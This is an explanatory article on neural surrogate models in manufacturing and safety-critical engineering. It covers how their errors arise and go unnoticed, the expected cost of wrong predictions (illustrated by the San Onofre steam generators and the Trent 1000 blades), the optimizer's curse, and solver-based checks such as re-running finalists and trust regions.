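# AI Surrogates in Safety-Critical Engineering: Assurance, Human Oversight and the Cost of Wrong Predictions in Manufacturing

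## What an engineering surrogate is and how it can be wrong without warning

An engineering surrogate is a fast model that stands in for a slow one. Engineers fit it to the results of simulations or physical tests, then use it to predict what the next simulation or test would have given. The slow model is usually a solver, a program that computes stresses, temperatures or flows from the governing equations of physics by numerical methods such as finite elements. One solver run on a complicated part can take hours or days, while a surrogate takes seconds or less.

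Engineers have long built surrogates by fitting polynomials, splines and Gaussian processes (a statistical way of interpolating between known results) to a limited number of solver runs. Newer surrogates are mostly neural networks, and many predict a whole field, such as the stress at every point of a part, whereas older ones predicted a few numbers. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) attributes part of this change to neural operators, which are networks that learn to turn one function into another. A single trained neural operator can cover a family of problems with different starting conditions and parameters.

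A surrogate returns an answer for every input, and a wrong answer looks much like a right one, which is a problem for parts whose failure can injure someone.

### From the real part to the prediction

The running example is a hypothetical metal bracket that holds a pump to a frame. An engineer wants to know the peak stress in the bracket under the heaviest load it will meet. Getting from the physical bracket to the surrogate's stress prediction takes three steps, and each adds an error.

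The engineer first replaces the real bracket with an idealised one, with uniform steel, perfectly rounded corners and a load that acts at a known point in a known direction. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) calls this abstraction, which covers simplifying a real system, emphasising some aspects and discarding others. The idealised bracket leaves out flaws such as a pore in the casting or an unevenly tightened bolt.

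Next, the solver calculates the stresses in the idealised bracket. It cannot calculate the stress at every point of a continuous shape, so it divides the shape into a mesh of small elements joined at nodes and computes an approximate solution on that mesh. LeMagIT's *Chez ANSYS, les agents IA automatisent aussi les processus de simulation* explains that the quality and fineness of the mesh affect both the result and the running time. For example, a coarse mesh tends to understate the peak stress around a tight inner corner.

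The surrogate then imitates the solver on the strength of a limited number of solver runs. It inherits whatever was wrong with those runs and adds an approximation error of its own. Written out, the total error is a sum:

surrogate − reality = (surrogate − solver) + (solver − exact solution) + (exact solution − reality)

Here the exact solution means the perfect solution of the idealised equations. The three terms can partly cancel or they can pile up. When developers test a surrogate against further runs of the same solver, they measure only the first term. If the solver puts the stress at the corner 5% too low, a flawless surrogate puts it 5% too low as well and gets a flawless test score. (How large the solver's own error tends to be is a separate matter with its own evidence.)

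### How engineers build a surrogate

The work starts with choosing the inputs. For the bracket, these might be the wall thickness, the radius of the inner corner, the position of the bolt holes and the load, each with a lower and an upper limit. Some commercial tools don't need a list of dimensions. Ansys SimAI, from the simulation company Ansys, takes the shape itself as input, as one of the firm's engineers explains in a promotional interview, Mynavi News' *「より速く」ではなく「より良い」設計へ* (2026); earlier surrogates could handle only shapes that someone had first reduced to parameters. Using the shape directly is convenient, but it removes the explicit list of limits, which makes it harder to tell whether a new shape lies inside the range of the old ones.

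The engineer then picks a few hundred combinations of inputs, spread over the chosen ranges, and runs the solver on each, which takes a lot of computing time. Lakshmanan and Chopra (2026), in *Hybrid Neural World Models*, used between 500 and 1,200 solver runs to train a surrogate for each of three physical systems. Firms with long archives can reuse past simulations, and SimAI's makers offer it for this purpose, though an archive probably holds more designs that looked promising than designs that came close to breaking. Other firms generate new data. PhysicsX, a London company that sells surrogates to manufacturers, trains its car models on automatic variations of 260 baseline designs, according to Deutscher (2026), in *PhysicsX reels in $300M to speed up hardware design with AI*. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Materials Science and Engineering* (2026) counts the shortage of high-fidelity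 training data as a primary bottleneck.

Training adjusts the network's internal weights until its output matches the solver's on the training cases. Lakshmanan and Chopra do this in the usual way, by minimising the squared difference between predicted and computed values. For a stress field, that difference is averaged over the whole part, but the decision about the part may depend on a few square millimetres of it.

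The engineer tests the trained surrogate on cases held back from training. These need to differ from the training cases, since near-duplicates make the surrogate look more accurate than it is. Lakshmanan and Chopra held back 100 to 200 simulations per system for the ordinary test, and two more sets of 150 to 250 each for conditions outside the training range. A large training set does not guarantee a good result. In *Discrete energy as an exact label-free training objective for finite-element surrogates* (2026), a network trained on 1,024 solved cases still had a relative displacement error of 0.16 on 256 validation cases, or about 16% of the size of the displacements.

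After that, an engineer enters a new bracket design, and the surrogate computes its stress field without running a solver.

### What firms use surrogates for

The most familiar use of a surrogate is searching among designs. A team that might compare a few dozen brackets with a solver can use a surrogate to rank thousands by weight and predicted stress, and can still check the best few with the solver before manufacturing. In an Ansys demonstration, GeomAI, a companion product to SimAI, generates new shapes for an exhaust manifold from earlier designs, and either SimAI or an existing solver evaluates them. In another example, PhysicsX's work for the offshore engineering firm Seatrium cut the time needed to optimise pipe layouts by about 40%, according to The Straits Times' *Deeptech unicorn PhysicsX opens regional hub in S’pore*.

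Manufacturers can also use surrogates to set up a process such as injection moulding, sheet forming, casting or additive manufacturing (3D printing). The inputs are machine settings such as melt temperature, press force or laser power, and the outputs are effects on the part, such as how far it warps, where the sheet thins or where pores form. The machine then makes many copies of the part using settings based on the prediction, so one wrong prediction can affect a whole batch before an inspection finds it. Rescale (2026), a vendor of engineering software, advertises surrogates that customers can use directly in production manufacturing.

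A surrogate built into a product or its controller runs while the machine is operating, when there is no time to run a solver. In April, Flexcompute (2026) announced that it had worked with the aerospace company Northrop Grumman to develop a model to predict, in real time, how thruster exhaust pushes on and heats nearby structures while spacecraft dock. The model also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction.

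Here errors can also compound, because each output influences the next input. *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (2026) reports a case from inside a running physics simulation, where the same feedback exists. The network had an R² of 0.98 per call (1 would be perfect agreement), yet it crashed the simulation within two steps, which at least made the failure visible.

### How far industry had taken this up by 2026

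Surrogates for all three uses are on sale. On 8 June 2026 PhysicsX (2026) announced that it had raised $300 million at a valuation of about $2.4 billion from investors including the chipmaker NVIDIA and the industrial group Siemens. It said its platform was deployed in aerospace and defence, semiconductors, industrial machinery, cars, energy and materials, and that its models served design, manufacturing and real-time digital twins (models that run alongside a working machine). Its partners include the aerospace firm Leonardo, the carmaker Audi and the mining company Rio Tinto. Its chief executive, Jacomo Corbo, said in *AI scale-up PhysicsX comes to Singapore with ambition to accelerate industrial innovation* (Subhani, 2026) that aerospace and defence are its largest sectors. Corbo expects AI inference to do the work of simulation "across the full engineering life cycle".

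Ansys, an older supplier whose solvers many engineers already use, is now part of the chip-design software company Synopsys. It released SimAI in 2024. With the 2026 R1 release, launched on 11 March, SimAI comes in a cloud version and in a desktop version for firms that hesitate to upload their data (Synopsys, 2026).

The speed claims come from the vendors. PhysicsX promises predictions in "seconds rather than hours or days", and Ansys makes the same comparison for the exhaust manifold. Rescale claims a thousandfold increase in simulation speed for its customers, and Flexcompute thinks its model could make mission preparation up to 100 times faster. PhysicsX's announcement includes no error figure. Seatrium's 40% is not directly comparable with these claims because it covers a whole engineering task, of which the simulation is only a part.

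### Why a wrong answer gives no sign

A solver has to satisfy equations, and sometimes it fails to. In a typical stress analysis, it starts with a trial solution, measures how far the forces are from balancing, corrects the solution and repeats. If the imbalance does not shrink, the run stops with an error message. An engineer can also refine the mesh and run the analysis again. A stress that keeps climbing as the elements get smaller is a reason to doubt the result.

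None of this applies to a network. It computes every prediction through a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions, with the same number of operations whether or not the input resembles the training cases. Unless someone adds a check, nothing tests the result against the balance of forces. Dovelos (2026) points out in *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* that there is also no grid to refine. And because the network has learned from fields that vary smoothly over most of the part, its output for an unfamiliar shape will tend to be smooth too. If someone adds a hole to the bracket where no bracket in the training set had one, the surrogate still produces a complete stress field, quite possibly without the sharp rise in stress at the edge of the hole.

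Lakshmanan and Chopra describe the same behaviour at shocks, moving fronts and contact between bodies, where surrogates "fail silently" and return a plausible field everywhere. They tested surrogates on a chemical reaction, a compressible gas and a bouncing ball, not on manufacturing processes. But contact also occurs in bolted joints and between a metal sheet and the die that forms it, which is good reason to expect similar failures there.

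A solver can also be wrong without warning. Dovelos planted five one-line bugs in a correct solver for the electrical impedance of an electrode in heart tissue. All five faulty versions converged and passed a mesh refinement study. One came within about 0.2% of the true impedance, an error nobody would notice. Another, with the conductivities of tissue and blood swapped, gave about 137 ohms instead of the correct 94. Dovelos also tested three solvers written by language models. One was correct. Another never solved the equation, yet its results converged as the mesh grew finer. The third failed visibly, returning no valid number, but still sent the operating system the exit code for success.

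A solver's warnings cover numerical breakdown, but not wrong equations or a load entered in the wrong unit. They still give the solver a limited advantage over a surrogate, because a network on its own has no comparable warnings.

### The terms engineers use for accuracy

Engineers check a simulation in two ways. Verification means showing that the program solved the stated equations correctly. Validation means showing, by comparison with measurements, that the model describes reality well enough for its use. For the bracket, a mesh refinement study contributes to verification, while strain gauge measurements on a real bracket in a test rig contribute to validation. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes standards on both, including one on terminology (ASME, 2026). Under its standard for fluid flow and heat transfer, engineers compare the solution with data for a specified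 variable at a specified point, so a successful comparison supports the model only for that variable at that point.

Surrogates do not fit this scheme well. A typical neural network solves no equations, so it has no solution process to verify. Comparing its output with solver runs is not validation, because it involves no measurement. *Artificial Intelligence in Materials Science and Engineering* finds no standardised method of verification and validation for machine-learned surrogates and argues that this hinders their adoption in sectors that depend on certification, such as aerospace. PhysicsX's customer list suggests that aerospace firms are buying them anyway, perhaps for design work well before certification.

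The quantity of interest is the number that the engineering decision depends on, such as peak stress for the bracket, drag for a car body, or distortion for a moulded cover. A surrogate can have a low average error and still get this number badly wrong. Suppose a surrogate predicts stress at 100,000 nodes and is exact at all but 100 around the inner corner, where the stress peaks and its predictions are 15% too low. The average error is only 0.015%, but the predicted peak stress is 15% too low. *Learnable composition for neural operators* (2026), which tested its method on flow around a moving airfoil, similarly warns that the method's low error in the field does not guarantee accurate integral loads, meaning the total forces on the wing section.

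The domain of validity is the range of shapes, materials and conditions for which there is evidence that the surrogate is accurate enough. It is usually smaller than the range of inputs the software accepts. For the bracket, it might be steel, walls of 4 to 8 mm, corner radii of 2 to 6 mm and steady loads up to 12 kilonewtons. An aluminium bracket with 3 mm walls is clearly outside this domain. A steel bracket with the thinnest wall, tightest corner and heaviest load permitted is harder to classify, because each value is within its limits but there may be no training case near that combination. Engineers call an input "out of distribution" when it is unlike the training cases. *Learnable composition for neural operators* identifies misplaced trust outside the validated regime as the main risk of such models.

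### The bracket in numbers

The example needs only a few assumptions. The bracket is acceptable if its true peak stress is at most 250 megapascals (MPa; one MPa is one newton per square millimetre). The surrogate's prediction *p* equals the true peak stress *s* plus an error *e*:

*p* = *s* + *e*, with *e* normally distributed, mean 0 MPa, standard deviation 10 MPa

The surrogate's mean error is zero, so it is unbiased and predicts too high as often as too low. About 68% of its predictions fall within 10 MPa of the true value and about 95% within 20 MPa. For now, we treat the solver's answer as the true value.

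Suppose the engineer accepts every bracket with a predicted stress of 250 MPa or less. A bracket whose true stress is 260 MPa then passes whenever the error is −10 MPa or lower, which happens about 16% of the time. This is a false accept, in which the surrogate predicts that a design will meet its limit but it does not. A bracket with a true stress of 240 MPa has the same 16% chance of a false reject, in which a sound design appears to fail, but a false accept can have far worse consequences.

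These assumptions favour the surrogate. They give its errors the same spread for every bracket, whereas a real surrogate is likely to do worse at the edge of its training range and beyond. They also rule out bias, but a network trained to keep its average error small may well underestimate the sharpest peaks, which is the dangerous kind of error.

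## What a wrong prediction costs in design and production

A 10 MPa error in the bracket's predicted stress can lead a firm to use a little extra steel or to issue a recall, depending on the direction of the error and how late someone notices it.

### False rejects are cheap and false accepts get dearer

Suppose the surrogate predicts 255 MPa for a bracket whose true peak stress is 248 MPa. The engineer thickens the walls until the prediction drops to 250 MPa, which takes about 2% more steel if stress falls in proportion to the added metal. That is 40 g on a 2 kg bracket and 4 tonnes over 100,000 brackets, or around 4,000 euros at a euro a kilogram. An aircraft maker would pay far more because the extra weight increases fuel use on every flight, but the error still wouldn't hurt anyone. Firms seldom discover such losses because they don't build and test designs they have rejected.

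The consequences of a false accept depend on when the firm discovers it. If a solver run on the chosen design reveals the error, the firm loses the price of that run and some redesign time. If a prototype cracks on the test rig, the firm has also paid for machining and testing and lost several weeks. If it has already ordered production tooling, it may have to alter or scrap moulds and dies. If the error emerges only in the field, every copy has the same weakness, and the firm faces recalls, repairs, idle machines and perhaps injured people.

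The cost of a wrong prediction about machine settings grows with the number of parts made before anyone inspects them. If a moulding machine makes 500 covers an hour at 4 euros each, and a surrogate has wrongly predicted that they will stay flat, an inspection at the end of an eight-hour shift will find 16,000 euros of scrap. An inspection after the first ten covers will find only 40 euros' worth, and at that cost measuring the covers is a better check than any simulation.

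### When a solver run pays for itself

Let *F* be the cost of a false accept and *c* the cost of a solver run that would catch it. Without a check, the expected loss is the chance of a false accept multiplied by *F*. A check is therefore worth its price when

P(true stress > 250 MPa, given the prediction) > *c* / *F*

At a predicted stress of 240 MPa, the chance that the true stress exceeds 250 MPa is again about 16%, assuming all true stresses were equally likely beforehand. If most candidates in a search are really above 250 MPa, the chance is higher. If a solver run costs 200 euros and a failed prototype costs 50,000 (both figures are invented), skipping the solver check at the 16% chance costs about 7,900 euros on average. The check is worth its price whenever the chance exceeds 200 / 50,000, or 0.4%, which under the normal distribution means every prediction above about 223.5 MPa.

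The same reasoning applies to rejected designs. If wrongly rejecting a bracket costs the 4,000 euros of extra steel, a solver run is worth its cost when the chance that the bracket is sound exceeds 5%, which is true of predictions up to about 266 MPa. So the engineer should check brackets whose predicted stress is between 26.5 MPa below the limit and 16 MPa above it. The range extends further below the limit because wrongly accepting a bracket costs more than wrongly rejecting one.

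A firm rarely knows in advance at which stage an error will surface, so *F*, the cost of a false accept, has to be an average. If prototype tests catch 95% of bad brackets at 50,000 euros each and the other 5% fail in the field at 5 million euros each, the average false accept costs 297,500 euros, of which field failures account for 250,000.

The rule excludes the cost of building the surrogate and assumes that the solver is correct. It also counts the full cost for every bracket over the limit, although safety margins would keep many of them from failing.

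### How much depends on rare, large errors

If a field failure costs 5 million euros and no prototype test comes before it, the check is worth its cost once the chance of a false accept exceeds 0.004%, or one in 25,000. Under the normal distribution, the threshold drops by only about 13 MPa, from 223.5 to about 210.5 MPa, even though the failure costs a hundred times as much.

But the result depends on the far tail of the distribution, where the engineer has no data. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation of 10 MPa, has a bell shape like the normal distribution but makes very large errors more common. Both distributions put about 95% or 96% of errors within 20 MPa, so an ordinary test might not tell them apart. Yet the chance that a prediction is more than 40 MPa too low is about 0.003% under the normal distribution and 0.3% under Student's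 t. The table adds an assumed 500,000 euros for an error found after tooling.

| Where the false accept comes to light | Assumed cost (euros) | Check pays above a chance of | Check predictions above, normal errors | Check predictions above, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 50,000 | 0.4% | 223.5 MPa | 213.5 MPa |
| Production tooling | 500,000 | 0.04% | 216.5 MPa | 169.5 MPa |
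| Field | 5 million | 0.004% | 210.5 MPa | 76 MPa |

The choice of distribution moves the threshold by 10 MPa for the prototype and by about 135 MPa for the field failure. In the second case, a firm that relied on the heavy-tailed curve would run the solver on nearly every bracket worth making.

More testing can't realistically settle which curve is right. To show with 95% confidence that such errors occur less than once in 25,000 predictions, an engineer would need about 75,000 test cases with no such error. At 200 euros each, they would cost 15 million euros, three times the loss they are meant to prevent. Lakshmanan and Chopra's ordinary test sets held 100 to 200 cases. When a part can fail expensively in the field, the expected-cost rule is therefore only as reliable as a guess about the tail, and that guess should be pessimistic.

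### The San Onofre steam generators

Field costs can far exceed 5 million euros. The San Onofre nuclear plant in California received new steam generators from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in 2010 and 2011. Hot reactor coolant flows through thousands of thin tubes in each generator and boils the water around them. On 31 January 2012, after about a year of operation, a tube in Unit 3 leaked and the operators shut the reactor down. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC (2012), reported wear on 1,806 of the unit's 19,454 tubes. On 381 of them, the wear exceeded 35% of the wall thickness, the limit above which the regulator requires a tube to be plugged.

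Mitsubishi had used one program, FIT-III, to compute how fast steam and water move between the tubes, and a second to calculate whether that flow would make the tubes vibrate. The second program needed the velocity in the narrow gaps between tubes, but FIT-III gave the velocity in the wide gaps, and nobody converted it. According to the NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Inspection Report No. 99901030/2013-201, Notice of Nonconformance* (2013), the research centre that ran FIT-III knew which velocity it was supplying, but the design section believed it was receiving the other one. By the formula and dimensions in that report, the narrow-gap velocity is more than twice the wide-gap velocity, so the vibration analysis started from much too slow a flow.

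FIT-III was a classical program, not a surrogate, but surrogate users would recognize the weaknesses in how it was validated and used. Mitsubishi had used only one of five validation methods, and the documentation did not tell engineers to stay within a validated output range. The NRC (2013) noted in another report that staff at the operator, Southern California Edison, repeatedly questioned FIT-III's results before accepting the design.

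The modelling's share of the damage is harder to establish. The NRC agreed with Edison that the probable cause was harsher flow than predicted, combined with changes in how Mitsubishi manufactured the Unit 3 generators. Those changes left the anti-vibration bars pressing less firmly on the tubes. Unit 2 also had worn tubes, but only six were worn beyond 35%. Mitsubishi had used the wrong gap velocity for five plants, but only San Onofre's tubes developed this instability, according to the NRC. The other four plants had enough margin to absorb the mistake. A wrong prediction can evidently go unnoticed through several successful products until a new design uses up the margin.

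The plant never reopened. Its owners sought $7.6 billion from Mitsubishi, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Edison awarded $125 million for San Onofre's faulty steam generators* (2017). This was the amount they claimed, not a measured loss. The arbitrators found Mitsubishi in breach of contract but held that the contract capped its liability. Edison International's *Form 8-K* (2017), a filing to the US financial regulator, gives the award as $125 million on top of $45 million that Mitsubishi had already paid. The owners had to pay $58 million towards Mitsubishi's legal costs. One of the three arbitrators dissented and would have awarded more than $1 billion. Insurers paid the owners about $400 million, according to Southern California Edison.

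The value of *F* in the checking rule depends on who calculates it. A supplier that sets *F* to its own capped liability will run fewer checks than its customer would want.

### The Trent 1000 turbine blades

The Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 is one of two engine types fitted to the Boeing 787. Some of its turbine blades corroded and cracked, and after several had broken off in flight, Rolls-Royce began replacing them with a new design. It could not refit every engine at once, so it used a model to predict how long each one could safely wait. The model combined fatigue theory with laboratory analysis of failed blades and monitoring data from each engine. It used a limited set of physical examinations to estimate the condition of blades that nobody had examined, which is similar to what an AI surrogate does, although the model was not one.

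On 5 December 2017 a blade broke in an engine of an Air New Zealand 787 climbing out of Auckland with 282 people on board. The next day the same thing happened on another of the airline's 787s. Both aircraft returned safely. *Interim report AO-2017-009* (2018), from New Zealand's Transport Accident Investigation Commission, reports that the engines had run 1,545 and 1,453 cycles, a cycle being one operation from start to stop. The model used to predict blade life would have let them run another 75 and 192 cycles, even though its removal dates already included a safety margin. Rolls-Royce could shorten the limits for individual airlines, but it had too few blade samples from Air New Zealand and so left the airline's engines with the full predicted life.

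Rolls-Royce then cut the limit by 400 cycles for this airline's engines, and made similar cuts for other airlines with little data. The 400-cycle cut was roughly a quarter of the life the model had allowed these two engines, and would have brought both in before their blades broke. It must also have brought in many engines that could safely have flown on, so the company accepted false rejects to prevent false accepts. The European regulator also required airlines to avoid fitting two high-cycle engines to the same aircraft, a precaution that did not depend on the model.

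Rolls-Royce maintained that the crack depths matched its model and left the basic model unchanged. But the teardown of the first engine revealed a crack deeper than the model's critical value, and TAIC thought the model might have underestimated how fast cracks grew in that engine.

A separate problem affected the high-pressure turbine blades of a later version, the Trent 1000 TEN. Rolls-Royce had told airlines that these blades would last 1,000 cycles. After sampling some of the hardest-worked engines, it found that a third of the fleet needed new blades sooner, according to its *Trent 1000 TEN high-pressure turbine blade life-cycle update*. The company began designing a more durable blade, but later had to lower its expectations for that one too. In November, Rolls-Royce (2019) announced a charge of about £1.4 billion, which included disruption and repair costs as well as future losses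 on a few contracts because of the lower durability estimate for the redesigned blade. The company found this error before the redesigned blade went into production, but after it had signed the contracts.

Rolls-Royce's final charge for the Trent 1000 in 2019 was £1,361 million, and the company estimated the cash cost of the engine's problems in service at £2.4 billion over 2017 to 2023. Insurance returned £173 million in 2019. In 2020 the company released £620 million of its provision for the engine (Rolls-Royce, 2021), so the original charge was itself an uncertain prediction. The company had expected certification of the improved blade in the first half of 2021, but it did not launch a durability package with a new high-pressure blade, which gets 40% more cooling, until 2025 (Rolls-Royce, 2025).

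These sums cover every fault in the engine, including some in the compressor, and the published accounts do not list the cost of wrong life estimates separately. A perfect life model would have prevented the two failures over New Zealand, but Rolls-Royce would still have had to replace the blades.

### Why losses from AI surrogates may stay out of sight

San Onofre and the Trent 1000 show what a wrong engineering prediction can cost, but neither involved an AI surrogate, so they do not show how often surrogates cause such losses. A lack of public reports would not show that surrogates are safe either. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a serious loss has occurred, and a one in ten chance that such a loss would become public, hearing of none should lower their estimate only to about 47%.

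One in ten is a guess, but there are good reasons to expect a low figure. When a prototype fails, the firm usually has no duty to tell anyone. Disputes between firms also often stay private. In the San Onofre arbitration, a protective order delayed the release of the full decision while the parties worked out what to redact. Outsiders would also struggle to trace a loss to a particular model. The mix-up over gap velocities is public because the NRC inspected Mitsubishi's procedures and emails and published its findings, whereas a manufacturer of pump brackets has no comparable inspector.

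Field failures also take time to appear. The corrosion cracking in the Trent 1000 emerged in early 2016, five years after the engine's launch, according to The Engineer. On the same timetable, a part designed with SimAI in 2024, the tool's first year, would not begin to crack before 2029, even if it had gone into service immediately.

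## The view that the surrogate may search but the solver must decide

A firm can catch a wrong prediction before it builds anything by running the solver on the design. Some engineers think it should always do so. They would let a surrogate rank any number of candidates, but would not put a design into production on its prediction alone. For the bracket, the engineer would rank 1,000 variants with the surrogate, run the solver on the best ten, and use the solver's results to choose among them.

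### Who holds the view

Simulation vendors recommend this for their own products. In *The Invisible Engine*, an article for Ansys, Vemparala (2025) writes that surrogates "don't replace your baseline 'truth' model" and advises engineers to keep solver runs for a short list of candidates. The advice also suits Ansys, which sells both solvers and surrogates. But in the Mynavi News interview, an Ansys product manager praises SimAI because designers can get results without knowing how to set up a simulation. To follow Vemparala's advice, those designers would need a specialist to run the solver on their short list.

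Researchers who develop new surrogates often take the same position. Shukla, Redding and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal Hypersonic Vehicle Design with Canonical-Coordinate Neural Operator Surrogates*, used a surrogate to scan 561 flight angles of a hypersonic vehicle. They conclude that the best use of such a surrogate is "to decide where the expensive calculations should be spent, rather than to replace them". They had not yet done the few tens of solver runs needed to confirm their preferred designs, so those designs still depend on the surrogate.

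*Decision-Gated Surrogate-Assisted Stochastic Optimization with Independent High-Fidelity Certification for Photovoltaic Hosting-Capacity Planning* (2026), a paper on solar power in electricity grids, is stricter. It recomputes every final figure with the detailed model on a separate set of cases, and does not count a case as safe if the solver fails on it.

*Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization with a Mixture-of-Experts Neural Operator for High-Confidence Design* (2026) presents a less strict version of this view. It uses a score that measures how far the winning design lies from the training data. If the score is at most 0.6, the engineer accepts the design without a new solver run.

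### Why the best prediction is usually too good

The strongest reason to re-run the winner is that a search for the lowest predicted stress favours designs whose stress the surrogate underestimates.

Suppose the engineer searches 1,000 brackets that all have a true peak stress of exactly 250 MPa, and the surrogate's errors are independent with the usual standard deviation of 10 MPa. The lowest prediction will be about 218 MPa on average, which is 32 MPa too low even though the surrogate is unbiased. When a false accept would be discovered at the prototype stage, the cost rule called for a solver run only if the prediction was above 223.5 MPa. An engineer who followed that rule would therefore accept the bracket with the lowest prediction without a solver run in about 98% of such searches.

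These brackets only just meet the limit. If they all had a true stress of 255 MPa, the lowest prediction would average about 223 MPa, and in more than half of the searches the engineer would accept a bad bracket without a check. The rule fails because its threshold is based on the assumption that all true stresses were equally likely beforehand, whereas in this search a very low prediction nearly always results from a large error.

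Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described the effect for business decisions. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their figures and gives a short proof, which carries over to the bracket. Let *a* be the bracket with the lowest prediction and *b* the one with the lowest true stress. Then *a* has a prediction no higher than *b*'s and a true stress no lower, so

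*p*ₐ − *s*ₐ ≤ *p*_b − *s*_b

The right-hand side is the surrogate's error on *b*. Since the true stresses alone determine which bracket *b* is, an unbiased surrogate's error on *b* averages zero. The error on the winner *a* therefore averages zero or less, whatever the shape of the error distribution.

The effect is largest when the candidates are equally good. With three equal candidates, the winner's estimate is too favourable by 0.85 standard deviations on average. If their true values lie one standard deviation apart, the average falls to 0.54. (*Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaces the original paper's figure of 0.22, which came from a simulation error.) Candidates for a mature product are probably closer to equal, because years of improvement leave many variants with nearly the same performance.

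Correlation between the errors weakens the effect. A surrogate tends to make similar errors on similar brackets. If it underestimates the stress at a 3 mm corner radius, it will probably do so at 3.1 mm as well. An error common to all candidates shifts every prediction by the same amount, so it does not change the ranking. If every pair of errors has correlation *ρ*, the average shortfall is √(1 − *ρ*) times what it would be with independent errors.

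| Candidates, all truly at 250 MPa | Average lowest prediction, independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 235 MPa | 239 MPa | 245 MPa |
| 100 | 225 MPa | 232 MPa | 242 MPa |
| 1,000 | 218 MPa | 227 MPa | 240 MPa |

If the prediction errors have a correlation of 0.5, the lowest of 1,000 predictions is on average above the 223.5 MPa threshold. But the shared error can be negative, so the design with the lowest prediction would still go unchecked in roughly 30% of searches.

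Real surrogates also have errors that are neither independent nor the same for all designs. The errors are often largest where training data are sparse, and an optimiser can easily end up there. *HFORD* (2026), on the design of inductors for millimetre-wave chips, calls the result an "optimization illusion". The surrogate is accurate on held-out cases and its best design appears to meet the target almost perfectly, but the solver shows that the design misses the target. In one comparison, the predicted and simulated performance curves had similar shapes, but the peak was shifted just far enough for the design to fail the specification. *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (2026) tries to prevent this by restricting the search to designs for which the surrogate is trustworthy under all the conditions the aircraft's manoeuvres create.

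Keeping close to the training data helps against errors of this kind, but not against scatter. Even if all 1,000 brackets lay well inside the training range, the winner's prediction would still be 32 MPa too low, and accepting it because its distance score is small would not avoid that error.

Smith and Winkler's own remedy is to combine each estimate with what one knew about the candidates beforehand. Suppose the candidates' true stresses are normally distributed around 250 MPa with a standard deviation of 10 MPa, the same as the surrogate's error. The best estimate for a bracket predicted at 218 MPa is then halfway between, at 234 MPa, and the chance that it exceeds the limit is about 1.2%. That is above the 0.4% at which a solver run pays for itself. Ben-Haim points out that the distributions are hard to obtain. An engineer exploring new shapes seldom knows the distribution of their true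 stresses, and for 200 euros the solver gives an answer that doesn't depend on it.

### Re-running the finalists and retraining on them

The simplest way to base the decision on the solver is to run it on the surrogate's best candidates and compare the results. *Deep Learning-Accelerated Surrogate Optimization for High-Dimensional Well Control in Stress-Sensitive Reservoirs* (2026) describes this procedure for oil wells. The surrogate finds the best control plan and the full simulator evaluates it. If the two results differ by more than a set tolerance, the engineer runs more simulations, adds these cases (called infill) to the training data and retrains the surrogate.

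Yeh (2026), in *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design*, tested this on power modules, which switch the current in electric vehicles and renewable-energy converters. A module contains chips soldered to a plate of copper and ceramic. Soldering and moulding bend the plate, stress the brittle ceramic and strain the solder. Yeh looked for layer thicknesses and a ceramic material that would keep all three effects small. He counted a design as an improvement only after the solver confirmed it.

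Yeh ran the solver on 60 designs, at about 2.9 hours each, and trained the surrogates on 48 of them. Each search then used the surrogates to evaluate 20,000 designs. Yeh picked 13 distinct finalists from several searches and ran the solver on all of them.

The surrogate predicted bending accurately, with an average error of 0.5% and no error above 1.1%. But it underestimated ceramic stress by 13% to 17% at the designs with the best overall balance, and by 26% at the designs chosen for the lowest stress. For those lowest-stress designs, it predicted about 9.6 MPa, lower than any design in the database. The solver gave about 13 MPa, which is higher than the 10.55 MPa of a design already in the database. The surrogate's predictions of solder strain were off by as much as 33% where the search had gone below any strain in the database.

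The search had drifted to the edges of the permitted range, where Yeh had little training data. Depending on the search method, 69% or 82% of the best-ranked designs had at least one layer thickness within 1% of a limit. The stress surrogate had already done badly on the 12 test designs, so there was some warning of the failure. But the engineer could not have known from a test score alone that the best-ranked designs also had the largest stress errors.

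After Yeh added the 13 finalists to the training data, retrained the surrogate and searched again, the error fell to between 1% and 3% at the balanced designs and to about 10% at the lowest-stress designs, where it stayed after a third round. On four designs that neither version had trained on, the average stress error fell from 14.0% to 6.7%. No round produced a design with lower confirmed stress than the best in the database, but the search found one that bends 4.8% less than the database's best.

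Part of the remaining 10% may come from the solver. On four designs, refining the mesh changed the computed ceramic stress by between −16% and +15%. The surrogate inherits such errors, so a search can also favour designs whose stress the solver underestimates. Re-running the same solver on the same mesh will not reveal the error.

Retraining can also make a surrogate worse. The solar-planning method therefore compares each retrained version's decisions with the detailed model's on held-out designs, and can go back to the earlier version. Even successful retraining improves the surrogate mainly where the search has been. *Adaptive Multi-Fidelity Structural Optimization under Fluid-Structure Interaction* (2026) deliberately limits improvement in this way, because it considers accuracy across the whole design space unnecessary. That is sensible for one search, but a colleague who reuses the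 retrained surrogate for a different bracket may be working in a region where retraining has not improved it.

### Limiting how far each step can go

An engineer who waits until the end of a search to run the solver may find that the search went wrong near the beginning. Trust-region methods avoid this by running the solver after every step. They confine the search to a small neighbourhood of the current design, the trust region, and change its size according to how closely the surrogate's latest prediction matched the solver's result.

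Say the solver puts the current bracket at 262 MPa. The engineer fits a surrogate to solver results near that design and allows each dimension to change by at most 0.5 mm. Within those limits the surrogate's best bracket has a predicted stress of 252 MPa, an improvement of 10 MPa. The engineer runs the solver on it and calculates

*r* = actual improvement / predicted improvement

If the solver gives 253 MPa, *r* is 0.9, so the engineer moves to the new bracket and doubles the permitted change to 1 mm. If the solver gives 264 MPa, the stress has gone up and *r* is −0.2, so the engineer keeps the old bracket and halves the permitted change to 0.25 mm. If the solver gives 258 MPa, *r* is 0.4. The stress has fallen, but by less than predicted, so the engineer adopts the new bracket and keeps the permitted change at 0.5 mm.

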